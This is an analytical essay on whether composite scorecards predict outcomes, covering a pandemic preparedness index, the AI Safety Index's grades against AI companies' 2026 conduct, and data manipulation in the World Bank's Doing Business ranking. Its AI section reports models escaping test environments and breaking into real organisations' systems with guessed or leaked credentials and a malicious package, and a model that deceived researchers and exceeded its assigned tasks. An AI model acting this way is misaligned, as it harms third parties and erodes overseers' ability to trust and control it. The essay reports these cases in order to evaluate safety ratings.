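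That is a reasonable argument, but almost all the figures for sub-Saharan Africa and much of Asia come from statistical models, whichever group produced them. These models estimate a country's deaths from other facts about it. If some of those facts are closely related to preparedness, the model may partly create the link that researchers then find. Several of the study's authors also work for the Nuclear Threat Initiative. They published the unfavourable results alongside the favourable ones, but their conclusion that the analysis "confirms" the value of preparedness is too strong, because the result depends on which estimates are used.

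Later studies are also inconclusive. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, from 2024, examined deaths in the first 300 days after each country's first case, accounting for income. Each additional 10% on the index was associated with 3% more reported deaths, but with 7% fewer deaths after correcting for incomplete data and 10% fewer after also adjusting for age. Only the last figure came close to statistical significance. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, found that among 59 countries, higher scores were associated with lower excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 but not from 2022 to 2024, and that the association was weaker among countries with similar incomes.

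The early claim that preparation made things worse now looks wrong, because it relied on death counts that understated deaths in countries that counted them less thoroughly. It is still uncertain whether higher scores on the index predict fewer deaths. Each adjustment was sensible, but researchers who keep adjusting until the answer looks right can make almost any index seem valid. It would be safer to choose the outcome, the date and the adjustments before looking at the results.

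### The category with the least weight

Ledesma and colleagues also tested the index's six categories separately. They used scores from the 2021 edition, but got nearly identical results with those from 2019.

| Category | Expert weight, 2019 | Correlation with age-adjusted excess deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 16.3% | −0.32 |
| Detection | 19.2% | −0.25 |
| Response | 19.2% | −0.34 |
| Health system | 16.7% | −0.29 |
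| International norms | 15.8% | −0.21 |
| Risk environment | 12.8% | −0.59 |
| Whole index | 100% | −0.39 |

The experts gave the least weight to risk environment, the category that best predicted deaths. By itself, it predicted deaths better than the whole index, and it was the only category whose link with deaths held with the other two sets of estimates. It also helps explain the American result, because the United States had the highest overall score but ranked only 30th among the 57 high-income countries on risk environment.

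Within the categories, some easily checked indicators predicted little. One records whether a country has completed outside evaluations of its health and veterinary systems. Countries that did well on it had slightly more deaths (a correlation of 0.17), but the link disappeared once the researchers accounted for income. Government effectiveness, which is much harder to judge from documents, had a correlation of −0.60 with deaths.

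These results come from one pandemic, and different strengths might matter in the next one. Detection might matter more than it did for COVID-19 if a disease mainly killed children, or if laboratories could contain it at an early stage. Weights refitted to the deaths of 2020 and 2021 could fail for the same reason as weights fitted to share returns in the 1990s, because both were fitted to a single period.

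Ledesma and colleagues write that the index's measures were only meant to list the resources and plans countries had, not to predict how they would respond in a crisis. If so, the publisher has some reason to keep its weights. A health minister can write an emergency plan or train more epidemiologists within a few years, but can do little about political stability or the quality of the whole civil service. Putting most of the weight on the risk environment would probably have made the index better at forecasting COVID-19 deaths but much less useful to the minister in deciding what to do.

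## AI companies' conduct in 2026 as a test of the scorecards

No published study appears to have tested whether an AI governance scorecard predicts what the rated companies or countries do later. Mushkani, for example, validates the AI Pluralism Index with three checks that don't involve later events: whether it covers the right topics, whether its scores correlate with related ratings, and whether coders agree with each other.

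*Computable Gap Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Governance in Children's Centres* (2026) proposes comparing a different kind of governance score with audit findings, disclosed privacy and security incidents, and regulatory penalties. A researcher could add this missing step to AI company scorecards in much the same way. Events since mid-2025 allow a rough attempt with the AI Safety Index, which has graded most of the leading companies more than once.

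### Choosing what to predict

At least four kinds of outcome could serve, and each has a weakness.

- **Commitments kept.** A tester compares the text of a promise with what the company did. This works only for precise promises, and Stelling and colleagues found many safety frameworks too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept its word.
- **Safety documents published on time.** A model card either appears by release day or it doesn't, so two testers will agree. But a punctual document can still be a poor one.
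- **Serious incidents.** These are closest to the harm that scorecards are about, but outsiders usually learn of them only if a company looks for them and reports them.
- **Releases or training runs delayed on safety grounds.** A delay costs money, which makes it harder to fake than a policy. It can also mean that the company built a bad model.

Enforcement of California's SB 53 may eventually provide better data. The law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what counts as a violation.

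The AI Safety Index attaches no probabilities to its grades, so readers can't infer from a C+ how likely a company is to break a promise. A fair test can only check whether companies with higher grades behaved better than those with lower ones. The table uses the last grade before each event, as far as the dates are known.

| Event | Earlier grade | What the grade suggested | For or against the index |
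|---|---|---|---|
| xAI releases Grok 4 without the promised model card (July 2025) | D+ or lower | Broken promises | For, weakly |
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weaken pause pledges (by June 2026) | C+, C+, C, D | The first three keep theirs, Meta may not | Against for the first three, for on Meta |
| Models from Anthropic, Google and Meta enter outsiders' systems during tests (disclosed July to September 2026) | C+, C, D | Fewer incidents at Anthropic and Google | Against, on a simple count |
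| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | C | More willing than most to delay | For, weakly |
| Anthropic delays a training run (November 2026) | C+ | More willing than most to delay | For, weakly |

### Grok 4

xAI's low grade before Grok 4 came from the index's first edition, in 2024. According to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in a forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, Anthropic got a C and the other five companies got a D+ or lower. A reader would have expected xAI to break a promise, but would have expected almost as much of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The index was right about xAI without having singled it out.

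The result in this case also depends heavily on how a tester defines a broken promise. xAI's draft framework set specific limits on dangerous capabilities. Stelling and colleagues report that in cyberattack tests Grok 4 exceeded the draft's limits, and that the final framework, published the following month, no longer contained them. A tester who counts only final commitments would record no breach of those limits. Yet the episode is better evidence than the missing model card of how xAI behaves when a limit becomes inconvenient.

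### Pledges to pause, and actual pauses

In its summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approached danger thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Three of the four had received the best grades in the winter edition, so those grades did not reliably identify companies that would keep their word.

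This is weaker evidence against the ranking than it seems. Four of the other five companies had no published framework, so they had no such commitments to weaken. The fifth, xAI, had already removed its draft limits. If every company that had commitments weakened or removed them, no grade could have distinguished companies that kept their commitments from those that didn't. The summer grades can't test the ranking either, because the reviewers already knew about the weakened pledges when they assigned those grades.

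The pledges look like a poor guide to the companies' later conduct. Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally in February 2026, but nine months later it unilaterally delayed a training run. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the delay runs from November to January and is meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. An indicator for pause pledges would have lowered Anthropic's score in the nine months before the delay.

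OpenAI also weakened its pledge and then slowed down. In August it paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). In September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (quoted in Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the model had disobeyed instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks.

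The cancellation fits OpenAI's Risk Assessment grade in the index fairly well. The Future of Life Institute had ranked OpenAI first in that category two months earlier because of its broad testing, and a company that tests less would have had less reason to cancel. But anyone predicting whether a company's training produces honest models would count the cancellation against OpenAI.

Delays can also bring good publicity. Nolan describes OpenAI and Anthropic as apparently competing to show which is more attuned to safety, while both were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's delay became public on 30 November, 11 days after its stock market debut (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Amodei said no incident had prompted it. The timing doesn't show that the motive was commercial, and losing six weeks of training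 is an expensive way to get publicity. Anyone testing the scorecards still needs to know how many lower-rated companies saw similar warning signs and carried on, and those companies have little reason to reveal it.

### Break-ins during tests

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models escaped from a test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which Claude models entered the systems of real organisations. Meta then reported a similar break-in, which CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* called the third such revelation in recent weeks. In September, Google confirmed three more incidents, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026).

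In the Google cases, an outside testing firm called Irregular had set Gemini an exercise against a fictional company that shared its name with a real one, and the test environment had an unintended internet connection. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used credentials it found in a public repository in the other two, then stopped when it identified the targets as real. In the worst of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model used credentials leaked by one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

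A simple count of these events reflects badly on the index. The four companies with the best Risk Assessment grades in summer 2026 were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, the same four that disclosed break-ins. If the other five companies count as having disclosed none, the correlation between Risk Assessment grade and disclosing a break-in is 0.94, which, read as cause and effect, would mean that careful risk assessment leads to break-ins.

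The more likely explanation is how many chances each company had to fail. Only a developer that runs hacking tests can have a model escape from one, and the index gives credit for running such tests and for bringing in outsiders. Irregular told Sabin that the same security issues lay behind the Gemini incident and similar ones at other companies, so several entries in the count are not independent and partly reflect one contractor's mistake.

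Some indicators still did poorly in this episode. Anthropic concluded that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe, partly because it had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. Safety benchmarks, which feed the index's Current Harms domain, were even less likely to help. Anthropic's incidents took between 10 and 34 hours of continuous work by the model, whereas *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 68% of the roughly 210 benchmarks it surveyed test single exchanges with a model.

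### Companies that look harder find more

The number of incidents Anthropic found depended on how it searched, so a company that had stopped after one scan would have reported a better record. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents, but the scan missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. When it checked those in August, it found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

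The total also depends on what counts as one incident. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven separate runs, because one model attacked the same target four times. As Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains, the four exclude a case reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Depending on the counting rule, Anthropic has four, five or at least eight failures, compared with Google's three.

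Late disclosure also distorts the test. The Gemini break-ins happened in May, and Google confirmed them on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported them. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests, and Google kept it quiet* reports that the silence lasted months. Irregular says it notified the companies in late July, so if Google learned of the break-ins then, it stayed silent for less than two months. Either way, a tester who stopped collecting data at the end of August would have given Google a clean record.

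The number of incidents that reaches the public is roughly:

reported incidents = chances to fail × failure rate × share found × share disclosed

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful company runs 10,000 risky tests and fails in 1 of every 1,000. It has 10 incidents, finds 80% of them and discloses all it finds, so the public hears of 8. A careless company runs 2,000 tests and fails in 4 of every 1,000. It has 8 incidents, finds a quarter of them and discloses half of those, so the public hears of 1 and the careful company looks eight times worse.

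Dividing incident counts by exposure would help. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six of the roughly 141,000 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, or about 4 in 100,000. No one can compare the companies until OpenAI, Google and Meta publish matching figures. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, finds that usage across the industry is growing much faster than recorded incidents. Its incident data mix actual harms, thwarted misuse and allegations in lawsuits, so the paper supports a conclusion about the direction of the trend but not its size.

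How a company discloses incidents may be a better outcome for testing the scorecards than how many it has. Based on the index's Information Sharing grades, a reader would have expected prompt disclosure from Anthropic (B+), OpenAI and Google DeepMind (both B-), and less from Meta (D+). This was right for Anthropic and OpenAI, which disclosed incidents themselves, but wrong for Google, which waited for a newspaper to report its incident, and for Meta, which made its own announcement.

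### Grades that change conduct, and harms that rarely happen

A scorecard's predictions can also look wrong because the scorecard changed how companies behave. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's chair, told Axios that the institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. If a D grade embarrasses a company into hiring auditors, and the auditors prevent an accident, a later study will find a low grade followed by good conduct. The grade will seem to have had no predictive value, even though it led to the improvement the publisher wanted.

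Stelling and colleagues warn that public ratings may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation, which would raise their grades without changing their conduct.

There may be no catastrophe to test the scorecards against for years. If each of nine companies had a 1% chance of causing one every year, there would be a 64% chance (0.99⁴⁵) of none in five years. A single catastrophe would provide little evidence about how the other eight companies should be ranked. Test break-ins are more frequent and may share causes with worse events, but nobody has shown that companies with more of them are more likely to cause a catastrophe.

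### What nine companies can show

Even a perfect outcome measure would leave the problem of numbers. Suppose grades and later conduct had a correlation of 0.5 across the nine companies in the index. Statisticians usually calculate the uncertainty by transforming the correlation r onto a scale where its error is roughly normal:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)) = 0.55

standard error = 1 ÷ √(n − 3) = 1 ÷ √6 = 0.41

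The 95% interval runs from 0.55 − 1.96 × 0.41 to 0.55 + 1.96 × 0.41, which converts back to a correlation between about −0.25 and 0.87. The data are consistent with both an index that predicts conduct very well and one whose higher grades go with slightly worse conduct.

With nine companies, only a correlation above about 0.66 can be distinguished from zero. An observed correlation of 0.5 would need 16 companies to be distinguished from zero, and about 70 to show that the true correlation was at least 0.3. The 0.94 correlation for break-ins easily passes the test with nine companies, but it can still mislead for reasons other than sample size.

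Fitting weights is even harder, because nine outcomes give only nine equations for the weights of the AI Safety Index's 37 indicators. A statistician could usually pick almost any values for 28 of the weights, solve for the other nine, and match the outcomes perfectly, even if the outcomes were random numbers. Requiring the weights to be positive and add up to 100% would rule out many solutions, but very different sets of weights could still fit about equally well.

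Testing the indicators one at a time doesn't avoid the problem. If none of the 37 predicted anything and they were unrelated to each other, there would still be an 85% chance that at least one passed a significance test at the usual 5% level by luck. A publisher could then raise that indicator's weight and cite real data in support.

Country indices cover enough cases to estimate a correlation reasonably well. With the Global Index's 135 countries and territories, a correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.36 to 0.62. But there is no agreed outcome to test their scores against, because nobody collects comparable figures on harm from AI in all those places.

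### Several editions, or one promise at a time

Following the same companies over several editions gives more data and controls for some differences between them, such as nationality. Meta, for instance, rose from an F in 2024 to a D+ in 2026, so a researcher could ask whether its conduct improved too. But grades change slowly. If nine companies received four grades each, and any two grades for the same company had a correlation of 0.8, the 36 grades would carry about as much information as 11 independent ones.

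The index also changes between editions. The summer 2026 edition kept 35 indicators from the winter edition and added two, one of which covers major safety incidents and how companies responded. Grading this is sensible, but it makes a company's past incidents part of its score. Anyone testing the index against incidents should therefore remove that indicator and count only incidents that happened after the grade.

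Single commitments offer a cleaner test because every company that made the same promise can break it. Stelling and colleagues list 18 companies that promised at the Seoul summit to publish a safety framework, and two thirds of them did. Neither of the two non-signatories they name, Alibaba and DeepSeek, published one. This is modest evidence that signing predicts publishing a framework, but not that it predicts safe conduct. Companies already planning to publish may also have been the most willing to sign.

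*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* is a model for larger tests, since its 16 companies and eight commitments give 128 company-commitment pairs to examine. Its scoring would need an "unknown" category like Mushkani's, to separate broken promises from those that companies may have kept but didn't document. Stability AI, for instance, got no point for testing its models internally because its document didn't distinguish internal from external testing.

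### Asking forecasters

Forecasters could help to set weights before enough outcomes exist to fit them. An organiser would ask them for the probability of a specific event, such as whether a company will publish a model card on the day of its next major release. The organiser would then show them one indicator and ask again. Once the answer is known, the Brier score measures the error of each forecast:

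Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The error is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the indicator is how firmly a company words its commitments. The forecasts in this example are invented, but the outcomes are real. Before February 2026, forecasters might have given Anthropic a 70% chance of keeping its pause commitment, and 80% after reading its firm wording. Anthropic dropped the commitment, so their error would have risen from 0.49 to 0.64. They might have given xAI a 60% chance of publishing a model card with Grok 4, and 40% after reading its vaguer wording. xAI didn't publish one with the model, so their error would have fallen from 0.36 to 0.16. Across the two cases, the indicator would have reduced the average error by 0.025.

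A publisher could weight each indicator by how much it improves forecasts across many questions. If the indicator for internal audit reduced forecasters' average error by 0.03, the one for whistleblower policy by 0.01 and the one for a signed pledge by nothing, their weights would be 75%, 25% and zero. To split the weight between two indicators that carry the same information, the organiser should show them to forecasters in random order and average the results.

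This would fix a problem with budget allocation, in which the tokens an expert gives an indicator reflect both predictions and values. A forecaster who cares deeply about whistleblowers gains nothing by pretending that protecting them predicts whether a company publishes model cards on time. The publisher could then add weight for values separately and state how much it added.

The method also has limits. Until the outcomes are known, a change in a forecast shows only that the forecaster found the indicator persuasive. Forecasters who already follow the companies may not respond to a useful indicator because they have already taken it into account, so the organiser should also recruit some who don't follow them. Questions have to resolve within months, which favours questions about documents and deadlines over questions about disasters. Asking 20 questions about each company still leaves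 a sample of only nine companies. A company that reads the questions can also change the answers, for instance by publishing a model card with little detail on the morning of a release.

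## The World Bank's Doing Business ranking: how a score can be manipulated

Better weights help only if the publisher wants the scores to be right. In 2017 and 2019, senior World Bank staff pressed the team behind the Bank's Doing Business ranking for particular results, and the team altered the data for four countries rather than the weights.

### Ten topics with equal weights

Doing Business rated 190 countries on how easy their regulations made it to run a small or medium-sized domestic company. Local experts, many of them lawyers, answered questions about an imaginary firm that obeyed every rule. (For the tax questions, the firm made ceramic flower pots and had 60 employees.) Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues (2021), in *Doing Business*, an outside review for the Bank, give the formula that put the answers on a common scale:

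score = 100 × (worst − y) ÷ (worst − best)

Here y is a country's raw result, such as the number of days it takes to register a company, and "worst" and "best" are benchmarks set by the Bank. The Bank averaged 41 of these scores into ten topic scores and then averaged the topic scores, with equal weights at both steps. Each indicator in a topic with four indicators therefore had an overall weight of 2.5%.

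The "getting credit" topic seems to have been an exception. According to azranking.az, an Azerbaijani website, 60% of that topic's score came from a 12-point index of legal rights in lending. One point on the index was therefore worth 0.5 points of a country's total score (100 × 10% × 60% ÷ 12).

Alfaro and colleagues called the weights arbitrary. There was also little evidence that the indicators predicted anything. The Bank's website cited academic papers in support of nine topics, but only one paper tested whether countries had better outcomes after improving their scores. The Bank also surveyed business owners, and their answers on how long it took to start a business barely correlated with the experts' answers across countries.

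Governments still cared about the ranking, which made front pages and came up in election campaigns. The Bank used it in 681 lending projects worth $15.5 billion. *On the Integrity of the “Ease of Doing Business” Indicators* (Morck and Shou, 2018) quotes an Indian newspaper report that a low rank led Prime Minister Narendra Modi to order faster reforms.

### China in the 2018 edition

After staff reported irregularities, the Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm's report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), describes how Chinese officials repeatedly complained in 2017 to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, that China's rank of 78th did not reflect its reforms. The Bank was asking its member governments for more capital at the time. The new edition was about to rank China 85th, because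 its score had improved but the scores of countries close to it had improved more.

On 17 October 2017, a day after the team had approved the report for printing, Kim's aides met the ranking's managers to discuss how China could rank higher. Over the next two days, Bank officials considered two changes of method:

- **Adding Hong Kong's data to China's.** Hong Kong ranked fifth on its own, and a simulation put the combined China at 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled this out for political reasons.
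- **Counting only the better of Beijing and Shanghai.** The Bank normally used a weighted average of the two. It also rated ten other large countries on two cities, so the change would have raised some of China's competitors too, and managers dropped it.

The team's leaders then looked for data points that were open to "reasonable question" and that they could change with the "least damage" elsewhere. One was the credit they had given China for a law on secured loans. Experts disagreed about the law's effect, and because the law was unique to China, a more generous score would not affect any other country's data. They changed that score and two others, on starting a business and paying taxes.

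China's score rose from 64.5 to 65.3, according to the Bank's later review, as reported in Lokmat Times' *China's position in World Bank doing business report slumps by 7 places* and by Udayavani. That lifted China seven places, back to 78th. A single extra point for legal rights would have accounted for more than half of the increase. Anyone who read the published rules would have seen either change of method, whereas the altered data looked like ordinary expert judgement.

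Machen and colleagues found no evidence that Kim directly ordered illegitimate changes, but thought his aides had probably acted to get a result they believed he wanted. Kim told the investigators that his staff might have misread his wish to be kept informed, and described talk of adding Hong Kong as "flippant" and probably a joke. The investigators concluded that Georgieva and her adviser Simeon Djankov, one of the ranking's founders, had pressed for changes to specific data.

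Georgieva, who by 2021 was head of the International Monetary Fund, denied asking Djankov to get involved and said she disagreed "fundamentally with the findings and interpretations" about her role (Devex's *The World Bank’s Doing Business scandal*). Djankov denied taking any part in revising the report and said he did not remember an email in which he called the changes "excellent work". The investigators found the staff's account more credible than these denials, partly because emails and building access records supported it.

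### Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition

Each edition also listed the countries that had improved most. In the draft for 2020, Jordan came first and Saudi Arabia second. Machen and colleagues found that Djankov, by then in charge of the team's department, told staff to move Jordan off the top. An employee went to Jordan to check its reforms and found that the data were correct. The team then raised Saudi Arabia by adding a point for legal rights and reducing the recorded time needed to comply with a new sales tax. The United Arab Emirates had a similar tax, so the team changed its data too, though its rank stayed the same. Djankov said the idea came from two senior officials responsible for the region, who denied it.

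Djankov suspected Azerbaijan's government of influencing the local experts, and the team checked the country's reforms and confirmed most of them. The team still left out three of the reforms, and staff said Djankov had ordered this. The omission lowered Azerbaijan's score by nearly two points and took it off the list of top improvers. Djankov told the investigators that a manager had made the decision, but defended it as correct.

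Djankov also brought forward a change in how the Bank scored protection for minority investors, after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score. Azerbaijan fell from 2nd to 105th on that topic, according to Gasimova. The Bank's managers later called the change technically sound and said it applied equally to every country. He maintained that it made the report more accurate, but admitted he might have been wrong to introduce it without first telling member countries.

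*Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020), an internal World Bank audit, found that nine of the 15 team members interviewed reported pressure to manipulate data, and eight of those nine said they had done so. Many feared losing their jobs if they refused. The Bank also had a financial interest, because it sold advice on improving Doing Business scores to some of the governments it rated, including those of China and Saudi Arabia. No comparable case of pressure has come to light at an AI scorecard, but SaferAI disclosed that it had helped with G42's framework, so it too was rating work it had advised on.

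### Chile and the changes of method

A separate dispute concerned changes that the Bank made openly. *How World Bank Unfairly Influenced Its Own Competitiveness Rankings*, a newspaper article reproduced by the Oakland Institute, reports that from 2006 Chile's rank moved between 25th and 57th, falling under the socialist president Michelle Bachelet and rising under the conservative Sebastián Piñera. In January 2018 the Bank's chief economist, Paul Romer, told the newspaper that he could not defend the integrity of the process behind the changes. Days later he wrote on his blog that he had seen no sign of manipulated numbers.

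In *Doing Business*, a post on his website, Romer recalculated the ranking using only the variables available for all five previous editions. Chile fell by 5 places instead of the published 21 to 23 places. Romer warned that other fixed lists of variables would give different results.

Augusto Lopez-Claros, who had run the Bank's indicators group, rejected the suggestion that the changes targeted Chile. In Mother Jones' *Lopez-Claros Replies to Charges of Gaming World Bank Rankings* (2018), he argued that other countries had introduced more reforms. Over four editions of the ranking, Chile introduced two reforms, Mexico eight and Colombia six.

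Morck and Shou audited the 2015 to 2017 editions and found no manipulation of Chile's data. They also measured how much each year's changes in method raised or lowered Chile's total score.

| Edition | Chile | Average country | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | −1.0 | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| 2016 | −1.0 | −1.1 | +0.1 |
| 2017 | −0.7 | −0.3 | −0.4 |

A net loss of 0.4 points against the average country could still explain the fall, because rank depends on the countries with similar scores, and a difference of 0.8 points moved China seven places. The audit's figures also partly support Lopez-Claros. Between the changes of method, Chile's score rose by about 0.4 points, while the average country's rose by about 1.3. However, much of that average gain may have come from countries far below Chile, since Chile moved only five places on Romer's fixed list. Most of Chile's fall therefore seems to have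 come from new measurements, but there is no evidence that anyone chose them to hurt Chile.

The World Bank told critics that shifts in rank caused by new methods were not an important problem with the ranking. That is hard to accept, because the Bank promoted the ranking as a way to encourage reform. A Chilean voter who read that the country had dropped 20 places could not easily tell that its laws had hardly changed.

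Morck and Shou also wrote that the Bank's layers of review made manipulating a single country's data "exceedingly improbable". They published this in June 2018, eight months after the team altered China's data for an edition their audit did not cover.

### The end of the ranking

The Bank paused the report in August 2020 and published corrected results that December, with China back at 85th and Azerbaijan among the ten top improvers (BloombergQuint's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data*). The World Bank (2020) still planned to publish the next edition. The World Bank (2021) instead discontinued the report on 16 September 2021, the day it released WilmerHale's findings.

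Alfaro and colleagues had recommended keeping the data but dropping the total score and the ranks. An earlier panel had given the same advice in 2013, but management had refused because the ranking attracted attention. Alfaro and colleagues also wanted the Bank to survey real firms and to assess the public services that businesses rely on as well as the burden of regulation. A draft plan for the successor, then called Business Enabling Environment, gave a more balanced picture of public and private actors, according to Forum New Economy's *Rethinking the World Bank's Doing Business Index* (2022).

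### Ways to tilt a score

The Doing Business team changed data, but a publisher can also manipulate a score by changing the scoring rules. In a hypothetical example, a publisher wants Company F to beat Company R. F scores 80 on policy and 50 on testing, while R scores 60 and 75. R leads when the two are weighted equally, but each of the five changes below puts F ahead.

| Change | Company F | Company R |
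|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 67.5 |
| Raise the weight on policy to 60% | 68 | 66 |
| Split policy into two indicators, all three weighted equally | 70 | 65 |
| Require eight outside tests for full marks instead of four | 52.5 | 48.8 |
| Leave out items with no evidence instead of scoring them zero | 90 | 67.5 |
| Add a third indicator, on which F scores 100 and R scores 80 | 76.7 | 71.7 |

A publisher could choose weights after seeing the results. The investigators did not report anyone doing this at Doing Business, but Bank officials did run simulations to see which change of method would help China, and a publisher could search for weights in the same way.

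**Splitting or merging indicators.** This too is only a possibility. The Bank did add indicators to several topics, which reduced the weight of the existing ones, but there is no evidence that it did so to help or hurt a particular country. The proposal to add Hong Kong's data was a related trick that would have merged two rated economies instead of two indicators.

**Changing the scale.** In the example, F ran two outside tests and R ran three. Doubling the number of tests needed for full marks halves both testing scores, which also halves R's advantage. The Bank openly changed its scale for tax rates, giving full marks to every country with a rate of 26.1% or less so that it would not reward the very lowest taxes. The investigation did not link this policy choice to any favoured country.

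**Changing the rule for missing evidence** can raise one score and leave another unchanged. Suppose the testing score covers four items. F has full marks on two and no evidence on the others, while R passes three and fails one. Leaving out the items without evidence, instead of counting them as zero, doubles F's testing score and leaves R's unchanged. The investigation documented something similar with Azerbaijan. Djankov defended omitting the country's reforms by citing an unwritten rule that let the team hold back doubtful ones, but some team members said they had never heard of it as an established principle.

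A scorer could also add an indicator that a favoured body already meets. The investigation did not document this either, but it did document the reverse, when Djankov hurried in a scoring change knowing that Azerbaijan would do badly on it. New indicators had a similar effect for Chile, with no sign of intent.

### When a change of weights is justified

New evidence about outcomes can justify changing an indicator's weight if the publisher based that weight on the indicator's predictive value and had already named the outcome. The evidence should also concern the current version of the indicator. Most of the research behind Doing Business predated the many revisions to its indicators, so it was a poor guide to how much weight the revised versions deserved.

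Better data can justify a higher weight, because a less noisy score predicts better. But the publisher has to check that the new data measure the same thing. Replacing the experts' estimates of how long it takes to start a business with the owners' answers might be an improvement. Because the two were almost uncorrelated, however, the owners' answers would be a new indicator, and its weight would need a separate justification.

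A publisher can also drop an indicator on which every company now gets the same score. Suppose every company scores 100 on an indicator worth 20% of the total, and two companies average 50 and 40 on everything else. Their totals are 60 and 52. If the publisher drops the indicator and scales up the other weights in proportion, the totals become 50 and 40, and the order of companies can't change. If it gives the whole 20% to one other indicator, the order may change, and the old indicator's lack of usefulness doesn't justify that. Companies may also be tempted to abandon a practice that no longer earns points, so it may be better to keep the indicator as a minimum requirement.

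Morck and Shou suggest changing methods only to fix confirmed problems, perhaps those identified in a peer-reviewed article and verified by an independent review. The change to the minority investor scores shows why a good technical reason isn't enough. The change may well have improved the indicator, but Djankov chose when to make it after he knew who would lose.

### Safeguards and what they miss

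Publishing the weights before anyone collects the scores prevents a publisher from choosing weights to fit the results. The Doing Business team had a custom of announcing a change in one edition and applying it in a later one, but nobody could show the investigators a written rule, so Djankov could ignore the custom. Even a written rule would not have protected China's data from manipulation, and it would not stop a publisher from using last year's scores to guess which companies new weights would help.

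Recomputing old editions under the new weights shows how much of a change in rank comes from the method. Whenever the Bank made a major change to its method, it recomputed one earlier year. Morck and Shou considered this helpful but inadequate, because data from before that year still could not be compared with the new scores. The Foundation Model Transparency Index did not do even this when it replaced most of its indicators in 2025. Recomputing is impossible if nobody collected the data for a new indicator in earlier years. If the old data were altered, the recomputed scores will also include the alterations.

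A publisher can also report the range of weights over which a rank holds. For Companies F and R, the weight on policy at which they tie is:

R's lead on testing ÷ (R's lead on testing + F's lead on policy) = 25 ÷ (25 + 20) = 56%

R therefore leads at any policy weight below 56%. Readers who see that figure will know that R's first place depends on a close judgement about the weight, and the publisher gains less by moving it from 50% to 60%. But *Weights, Robustness & Composite Indicators* (Seth, 2021) points out that weights are only one of the many "moving parts" an index's producer can set. The range of weights does not test the scale, the list of indicators or the accuracy of the data.

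### Giving each company its best weights

Van Puyenbroeck and Rogge (2019) give the formula for the standard "benefit of the doubt" method, which in words is:

score = the highest value, under any weights, of (own weighted total ÷ best weighted total in the group)

A score of 1 means that some set of weights would put the company first or tied for first. F gets 1 by putting all the weight on policy, and R gets 1 by putting it all on testing. Suppose a third company, T, scores 55 on policy and 60 on testing. T does best relative to the leader with a policy weight of 56%, which gives it a total of 57.2, while F and R each total 66.7. T's score is therefore 57.2 ÷ 66.7, or 0.86, which means that no set of weights would put it first.

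The method works better as a check on complaints than as a published grade. F gets a perfect score because it can ignore its mediocre testing, and a company with excellent documents and no security would get one too. With nine companies and 37 indicators, any company that came top on a single indicator could put all the weight on that indicator and score 1.

*One Market, One Number* (Cherchye, Lovell and colleagues, 2005) deals with this by limiting the weights to the range of expert opinion. If experts agree that policy deserves between 30% and 50%, F's best score drops to 65 ÷ 67.5, or 0.96, while R's stays at 1. Somebody still has to choose the experts and the limits, which gives a publisher another way to tilt the result. If staff have inflated a company's data, the method will calculate that company's best weights from the false figures.

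### Protecting the data

The changes to China's data would have passed all of these checks on weights, so a publisher also needs controls on who can alter a score and when. Machen and colleagues recommended keeping the ranks within the team until the report was final. That would have made it much harder for Kim's aides to ask for a different result, because they would not have known that China was about to fall in the ranking.

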